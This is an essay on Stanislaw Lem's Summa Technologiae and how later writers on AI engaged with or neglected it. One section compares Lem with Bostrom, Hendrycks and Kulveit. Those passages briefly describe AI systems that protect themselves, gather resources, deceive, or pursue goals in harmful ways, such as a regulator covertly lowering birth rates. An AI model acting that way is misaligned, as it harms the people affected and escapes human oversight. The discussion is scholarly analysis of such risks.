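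Golem also contradicts a point Lem made in *Summa*. Asked why a technological civilisation arose where it did, Golem replies that there is no mystery, because if there are enough rats in a maze, one will find the way out by accident. Lem had criticised Lévi-Strauss for almost the same answer, arguing that what looks like luck usually has causes that a better science would find. Either Lem had changed his mind by 1973 or he wanted a machine that looks at people from so far above that such causes no longer interest it.

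Lem's refusal of Golem's programme is odd, because Golem does not quite have one. It tells its audience that urging them to autoevolution "would be ridiculous" and that they will get there gradually by themselves. This is a forecast, much the same as the one Lem had made in his own name in 1964, though Golem's closing line about man saving himself sounds like approval. In his comment, Lem rejects the value Golem places on the outcome. A mind that consists of curiosity would lose nothing by giving up everything except reason. Lem thought the rest was worth keeping, and he gave Golem no argument to show that it was not.

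## How later writers on AI have used Lem

Lem's complaints about priority extended beyond the selfish gene. In the late 1990s the American historian George Dyson published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a book about intelligence evolving in machines. Lem told an interviewer that it was decent but had come thirty years after his own work. Leś points out that Dyson was building on a letter Samuel Butler wrote in 1863, a century before Lem's work. Leś also suspects that Lem read the book in a hurry, since Dyson looked for machine intelligence in the internet, for which Lem had no respect.

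That Lem wrote something first is poor evidence that he influenced later writers. Zylinska correctly notes on the University of Minnesota Press blog (2013) that Lem's view of evolution predates Dawkins's "blind watchmaker" by more than two decades. But Dawkins was answering the theologian William Paley, who argued in 1802 that living things need a maker just as a watch does, and Dawkins could have written the same book without Lem.

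The American journalist Kevin Kelly knew of Lem's fiction. His *Out of Control* (1994) treats nature as both a machine and a designer that engineers should imitate and then surpass, which is very close to the slogan of *Summa*. According to Leś, Kelly mentions Lem only once, for a story about a professor who keeps artificial minds in boxes and feeds them imaginary worlds, and adds that the Bible had the idea millennia earlier. He never mentions *Summa*, and the likeness alone doesn't show that he drew on it.

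### Konior and the technologies that change "us"

The media theorist Bogna Konior has probably done more with *Summa* than any other recent writer on AI. In a chapter of the collection *Imagining AI*, Konior (2023) presents Lem as "a formidable technology theorist" and warns against using him as an example of "non-Western AI". Scholars who look for such examples often hope that other cultures will supply a gentler and more ethical technology. Konior says Poland is not foreign enough for this purpose, since people have argued for at least two centuries about whether it is eastern or western. *Summa* would disappoint these scholars anyway, because Lem takes a detached view of what technology does to human beings.

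Konior also claims that Lem discards human-centred ethics as a relevant perspective, which goes too far. Lem's examples of the steel mill that dismisses its workers and the regulator that secretly lowers the birth rate are both ethical and centred on human beings. Her later essay, "Existential Technologies", is fairer on this point and quotes Lem at length on the responsibility of scientists. It appeared in the first issue of Antikythera, a journal on the philosophy of computation launched in May 2025.

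The essay grows out of a few lines in the first chapter of *Summa*. Lem wonders whether people might one day control the processes inside the Sun, and remarks that so far human beings have not grown, only their capacity for good and evil. The Polish verb, *wyogromnieć*, suggests growing in stature, and Konior takes this to mean becoming noble. She then asks whether the technologies that ennoble us might be different from the ones with which we help and harm one another. The question leads her to two categories:

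- **Functional technologies** are the ones people use on one another, for good or ill, such as medicines, weapons, transport and power stations.
- **Existential technologies** change what kind of beings survive, and whether anyone could still call them "us". Her main example is language, which altered memory, thought and the sense of self.

The distinction is useful because people debating a new technology usually ask who will gain and who will lose, and assume that the winners and losers will be people like us. But the idea is more Konior's than Lem's. She admits that he never returned to the thought, and his next remarks undercut it. He says that someone able to switch stars on and off could also destroy inhabited planets. That is the ordinary capacity for good and evil on a larger scale, so the passage doesn't support the idea of a noble technology outside morality.

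Konior also says that people may recognise an existential technology only after thousands of years, and that one technology may belong to both categories. Writing, for example, began in Mesopotamia largely as a way of keeping accounts, and its first users could not have known how it would change human thought. Konior's view is faithful to Lem, who thought that nobody can intend the largest effects of a technology. But it also means that the category is of little help in deciding what to build now.

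One branch of existential technology is "anthropoforming", a word Konior borrows from the theorist Helen Hester for changing people to fit a planet instead of terraforming the planet to fit them. Lem's gills for living under water are a clear example. Konior also includes matchmaking by algorithm, love affairs with chatbots, digital replicas of the dead, and the attempt to grow eggs and sperm from ordinary skin cells, which would let a man be a child's genetic mother. She says the remaining barrier is social, not scientific. That was premature for eggs grown from skin cells, since biologists had bred mice from them but had not yet made a usable human one. Dating apps differ from Lem's marriage machine because they match people by their stated preferences and the people they choose, not by their genes.

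### AlphaFold as a gnostic machine

Konior's other branch consists of "gnostic" technologies, named after the theory-making machine in *Summa* whose results no human could follow. She thinks such machines already exist. Her main example is AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. She also mentions programs that search radio telescope data for signs of other civilisations, and others that look for patterns in the songs of birds and whales. She says these systems contribute to knowledge "without making it intelligible".

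AlphaFold partly fits this description. Biologists had hoped for decades to work out a protein's shape from the laws of physics, and the network predicts the shape without that derivation. However, Lem's gnostic machine produces a theory, though an incomprehensible one, whereas AlphaFold produces answers about individual proteins, much as the first generation of molecules on Lem's information farm modelled individual processes.

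People can also check AlphaFold's predictions without understanding how it works. A laboratory can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction, as the organisers did in the 2020 contest that made the network's reputation. AlphaFold had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out. Konior claims that gnostic technologies displace human thought as the main source of authority about the world. In a note, she concedes, more convincingly, that on a strict definition of knowledge AlphaFold knows nothing, and that knowledge appears only when people interpret and test its results. Lem's worry applies to subjects where no experiment is possible, such as a plan for an entire economy.

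### The case against longtermism

Konior uses Lem most ambitiously to argue against MacAskill, who compares present-day humanity to an imprudent teenager whose choices will affect a very long life. She argues that whatever lives on Earth in 500 million years may still value efficiency and survival but is unlikely to share our morality, so we cannot say what would be good for it. She adds that even over a few centuries, good intentions produce results nobody wanted, as with Weber's thrifty Protestants.

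The first step is less damaging than it seems, because MacAskill accepts much of it. In *What We Owe the Future* he argues that moral views often prevail by historical accident, using the abolition of slavery as his example. He fears that some future power could use AI to make its own values permanent, so he wants societies to keep their options open and continue experimenting. This is close to Lem's demand that the next model of human being should above all be able to change again. MacAskill also doesn't assume, as Konior's description suggests he does, that technological progress improves the world by default. Engineered plagues are among the dangers he most wants to prevent.

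Changing morals also don't undermine the long-term aim of preventing extinction. If humanity dies out, there will be no later morality of any kind, so people can pursue that aim without predicting what their descendants will value. Konior might answer that we have no reason to preserve beings whose morals would appal us. But Lem said that the morals of the Levallois people would terrify us, just as ours would no doubt have terrified them. It doesn't follow that they should have been indifferent to whether anyone came after them.

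The second step is stronger, and it counts against any plan to improve the distant future by spreading particular values or institutions today. But it counts equally against Konior's closing advice to "keep stubbornly pushing toward alienation, artificiality, the unknown" and everything else that human ideologies fail to tame. If nobody can tell where a technology leads, pushing it forward is no better justified than holding it back. Lem's test for such cases was whether an act can be undone, and that test favours caution.

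Konior may also overstate how unpredictable evolution is. In another note she observes that separate lines of descent often arrive at similar solutions. Eyes, for example, have evolved many times. If technology behaves in the same way, we can predict some features of a distant future, though not its morals. Lem also thought that at least the order of discoveries was predictable, since no one could reach the atomic age without going through coal and electricity.

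Konior explains Lem's outlook partly by his life. He survived Soviet and German occupation and then lived under a government he had not chosen, and she thinks Eastern Europeans with such experiences learned to see technology as a force that comes from outside and that nobody controls. This is plausible as biography but weak as an argument about technology, because an occupied people can lack control while others, like those who gave the orders in Lwów, have it. Lem had also drawn a different conclusion from communist rule in *Dialogi*, where he traced the failures of planning to a specific fault, the delay in its signals, and still hoped that science could design something better.

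### Evolved, designed or trained

The biophysicist Peter Butko made an early case in English for *Summa* as a scientific work in "Summa technologiae: Looking Back and Ahead", a 2006 essay in Swirski's collection *The Art and Science of Stanislaw Lem*. According to Konior, Butko ranks the book with *The Selfish Gene* and Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 bestseller about minds, machines and self-reference. In his view, *Summa* was the first to deal comprehensively with some of the topics that made those books famous. Butko later translated *Dialogi*. His comparison is reasonable as a judgement of the books' content, but the other two shaped how a generation of English-speaking readers thought about genes and minds, and *Summa* had no chance to do that.

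In a 2026 blog essay, Brown credits Lem with anticipating deep learning and, more specifically, with the insight that people would evolve machine intelligence rather than design it. The best evidence for the more specific claim is a passage on how to model the world. Lem says a device that works "more or less" well would be a better start than one that decides by strict logic what is true and false, because evolution produced approximate devices first. This was a good guess at a time when many researchers hoped to program intelligence as a set of logical rules.

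Brown's summary of Lem is less reliable. Brown quotes Lem as saying that evolution constructs philosophers, while "[design]" constructs only philosophies. Lem wrote "ours", meaning our language as opposed to the language of the genes. He was comparing two ways of storing and using information, and Brown's substitution turns the comparison into a judgment about how to build machines.

The choice between evolving and designing also leaves out training, which is how engineers build neural networks. Evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that work, whereas training calculates which way to change each number in the network. With billions of numbers, random changes would take far too long. People also choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of success. Training therefore has a goal, as design does, although its results can surprise the trainers, as evolution's would.

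Brown also thinks Lem was right that machine minds would be alien, and points out that language models fail at some easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. Lem expected machine minds to be much stranger than that, writing that a machine's personality would differ from ours "as a human body is different from a microfusion cell". A language model learns from human writing and converses in it, so much about it is very familiar despite its oddities.

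Brown lists "Trurl's Electronic Bard", a tale from *The Cyberiad*, among Lem's forecasts of language models. Trurl wants to build a machine that writes poetry. He reasons that a poet's mind is the product of a civilisation, which is the product of an earlier one, and so on back to the beginning of time, so he simulates the history of the universe. The resulting machine writes brilliant verse on request, as language models now do, but their makers trained them on existing writing, without the simulation Trurl thought necessary.

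### Copies of a person

In *Algorithmic Idealism II*, Sienicki (2025) also takes up Lem's puzzles about copying people. The paper opens with the sixth chapter of *Summa*, where Lem asks what technology could do to personal identity. It then turns to the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right connections to one's present memories and character, whether or not that person is oneself.

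Sienicki uses Lem and Parfit to introduce a theory called algorithmic idealism, which treats a person at any moment as a pattern of information. Wherever that pattern occurs, it is the same person, so the traveller in Parfit's teleporter survives. Lem is an odd source for this view, since Philonous in *Dialogi* denies that an exact copy of a man would be the same man. The difficulty is clearest if the teleporter malfunctions and leaves the original alive. The two men share one pattern for an instant, then begin to differ. The theory can say that one person has become two, but that would not comfort the original if a technician offered to kill him.

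Konior reports that Lem takes a more open position in *Summa*, where he speaks of an "existential relativity" in which identity depends on the relation between the original and the copies. Sienicki also presents six sentences as Lem's words, with a Polish version of each but no page numbers, so a reader cannot easily check how closely the theory's account of Lem matches what he wrote.

### Lem the storyteller, Lem the prophet

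Most people who write about Lem study literature, and they usually read *Summa* for what it explains in his fiction. The American critic Katherine Hayles is the most interesting of them for a reader concerned with AI. In an essay published in 2013, when the English translation of *Summa* came out, she calls *Summa* and *The Cyberiad* mirror images. Lem hoped that *Summa* would earn him a hearing among scientists, and she thinks the strain of trying made his prose ponderous. He dismissed some ideas there as ungrounded science fiction, but a year later he used them as jokes in *The Cyberiad*, which let him explore their ethical side.

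On this reading, the comic tales depict some of the society that Frelik found missing from *Summa*. Trurl and Klapaucius often build machines for a customer, such as a king, whose wishes determine what the machine does and who suffers for it.

Hayles also says that *Summa* is of interest today mainly for ideas that nobody has yet taken up seriously. Popular writers instead value the predictions that seem to have come true. 421's *Summa Technologiae by Stanislaw Lem*, a recent article that places the book in the Soviet Union, credits Lem with foreseeing search engines, virtual reality, AI, nanotechnology and something like social networks. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, look to *The Cyberiad* for what societies run with AI might look like, because they consider some science fiction visionary. A list of successful predictions is easy to compile in hindsight. Showing that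 Lem had a good method would also require counting his failed predictions, including the hovercraft that were to replace cars and the molecules that were to grow into theories.

*Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa* ("The Mirror of Humanity"; Sobota 2023, in Polish) compares Lem's artificial minds with those of Philip K. Dick and brings in the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that his answers convince a native speaker, yet he understands none of them. Dneprov's story about the crowd that translates Portuguese makes the same point, and Lem discussed it in *Summa* sixteen years before Searle. The answer Lem endorsed there is also the best-known reply to Searle, that the whole system understands even if the man does not. The match is close, but Searle's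 critics could easily have thought of this reply themselves.

### Arguments that match

Some of the most influential arguments about the future of AI overlap with Lem's. This doesn't show that later writers learned from him, and the differences are often more informative than the similarities.

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the technological singularity, holds that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, while technology as a whole keeps accelerating. Lem likewise distinguished the development of one technology, such as the airship, from that of technology as a whole. But according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil extends the acceleration back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence, and calls the spread of order the purpose of technological change. Lem expected exponential growth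 to be brief and saw no purpose in it. He would probably have said that Kurzweil, like a caveman dreaming of larger flints, was imagining the future as an enlarged version of the present.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) attributes accelerating progress to existing inventions combining into new ones, and finds a similar pattern in living things. Lem explained technological progress the same way in the note on technology's family tree, but he thought established species could not combine in this way.

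The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) traces this prediction to von Neumann and Good. One route Vinge described was "intelligence amplification", in which people and computers work so closely together that the pair becomes superhuman. The phrase goes back to Ashby, who was also Lem's source, and this is enough to explain the resemblance between Lem and Vinge. Prisco, in *Stanislaw Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, sees another resemblance in that both men expected developments that nobody can now imagine. Unlike Lem, Vinge was willing to give a date.

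In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes machines that fulfil the wording of a goal in a way the people who set it would hate. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a permanent grin. Lem's regulator, which lowers the birth rate by promoting a tooth medicine, is a subtler case of the same failure. The two writers disagree about revolt. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still pursue a trivial goal for ever. Lem called the fear of a revolt a myth, and in *Golem XIV* the machines outgrow the goals their builders gave them. If Bostrom is right, Golem's indifference to power is luck, and nobody should expect the next machine to share it.

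Dan Hendrycks, an American AI researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armies which hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those that hesitate, so that selfish and deceptive systems will tend to spread. Lem's steel mills face the same pressure, because waiting for human approval slows down a mill's brain. *The Invincible* suggests that what selection favours depends on the surroundings, since on Regis III it favoured machines too simple to deceive anyone.

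*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, comes closest to the end of Lem's fourth chapter. They argue that people could lose control of their societies without any machine seizing power. Markets and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and once AI can fill these roles, the incentive to serve people weakens. Lem also imagined a quiet loss of control, in which machines only give advice and humanity always follows it. He blamed it on ignorance, since nobody could judge the advice. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hold even if everyone understood the machines perfectly.

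Lem's own plots had forerunners too. Taylor and Dorin describe *The Machine*, a story by the American writer John W. Campbell, in which people depend on a benevolent machine and come to worship it. The machine leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it. Golem also leaves, though Lem gives no reason. The similar plots alone don't prove that Campbell influenced Lem.

### Why so few AI writers cite him

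In 2007 the American journalist Lee Billings attended the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference about superhuman AI and the obsolescence of human beings. In the evenings he read fragments of *Summa* and found that they covered the same topics as the day's talks. He wrote in "The Book No One Read" (*Nautilus*, 2014) that very few of the people he asked knew the book or even its author. This is one reporter's experience at one event, but the people he asked had the most reason to be interested.

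The obvious explanation is that *Summa* had no full English translation until 2013, although the scholar Peter Swirski and a German software developer, Frank Prengel, had translated parts of it. Prisco thinks that an early translation would have put Lem's vocabulary into general use, so that we might now say "intelectronics" for artificial intelligence and "phantomatics" for virtual reality. He is probably wrong about "intelectronics", because American researchers had coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, nine years before the Polish edition. "Phantomatics" would have had a better chance, since "virtual reality" caught on only in the 1980s.

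Language cannot be the whole explanation, because much of Lem's thinking was available in English as fiction, including *The Cyberiad* from 1974 and *Golem XIV* from 1984. *Cybernetics and a Humanistic Fiction* (Rothfork, 1977) was already discussing Lem's cybernetics for American readers. Those who knew his work treated it as literature. Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanist thought names Lem alongside Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein as one of the science fiction authors who explored how technology could transform the human condition.

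Hayles holds Lem largely responsible for the delay in translating the book. According to Leś, she says that Lem responded to proposals for a translation with bluster, doubted that American translators could do it well, and seemed to expect the kind of money Hollywood pays for a bestseller. Lem told an interviewer that it hurt him that nobody in the West except the Germans had dared to translate the book.

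Leś also gives reasons unrelated to language. Lem belonged to no research institution, and he wrote across so many disciplines that specialists corrected the parts they knew and left the rest alone. He wanted opponents who would develop his ideas, but most of them only pointed out his errors. Leś thinks Lem made matters worse by quarrelling, and cites the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, who doubts that Lem would have joined the scholarly community if invited.

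A further reason may be that Lem offers AI safety researchers little they can use. Good's 1965 paper gave them a short argument with a definition and a conclusion. Lem gives them parables, which are harder to cite and build on, and he tells anyone worried about a machine takeover that the worry is medieval. The parts of *Summa* most relevant to their work, about regulators that do harm while obeying every rule, are in the middle of a long chapter, under a heading he coined.

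Writers on AI did not take Lem up soon after *Summa* appeared in English in 2013, which suggests that the missing translation had not been the main obstacle. Interest came mostly from the arts and humanities. e-flux's *Summa Technologiae (The Lem Seminars)* (2021) announced the closing conference of six online seminars on his work, covering subjects from film to computer science, and Konior's essay appeared in a philosophy journal. In December 2025, twelve years after the translation came out, that journal's editor, Benjamin Bratton, told his followers that *Summa* was "the most amazing book you have never heard of".
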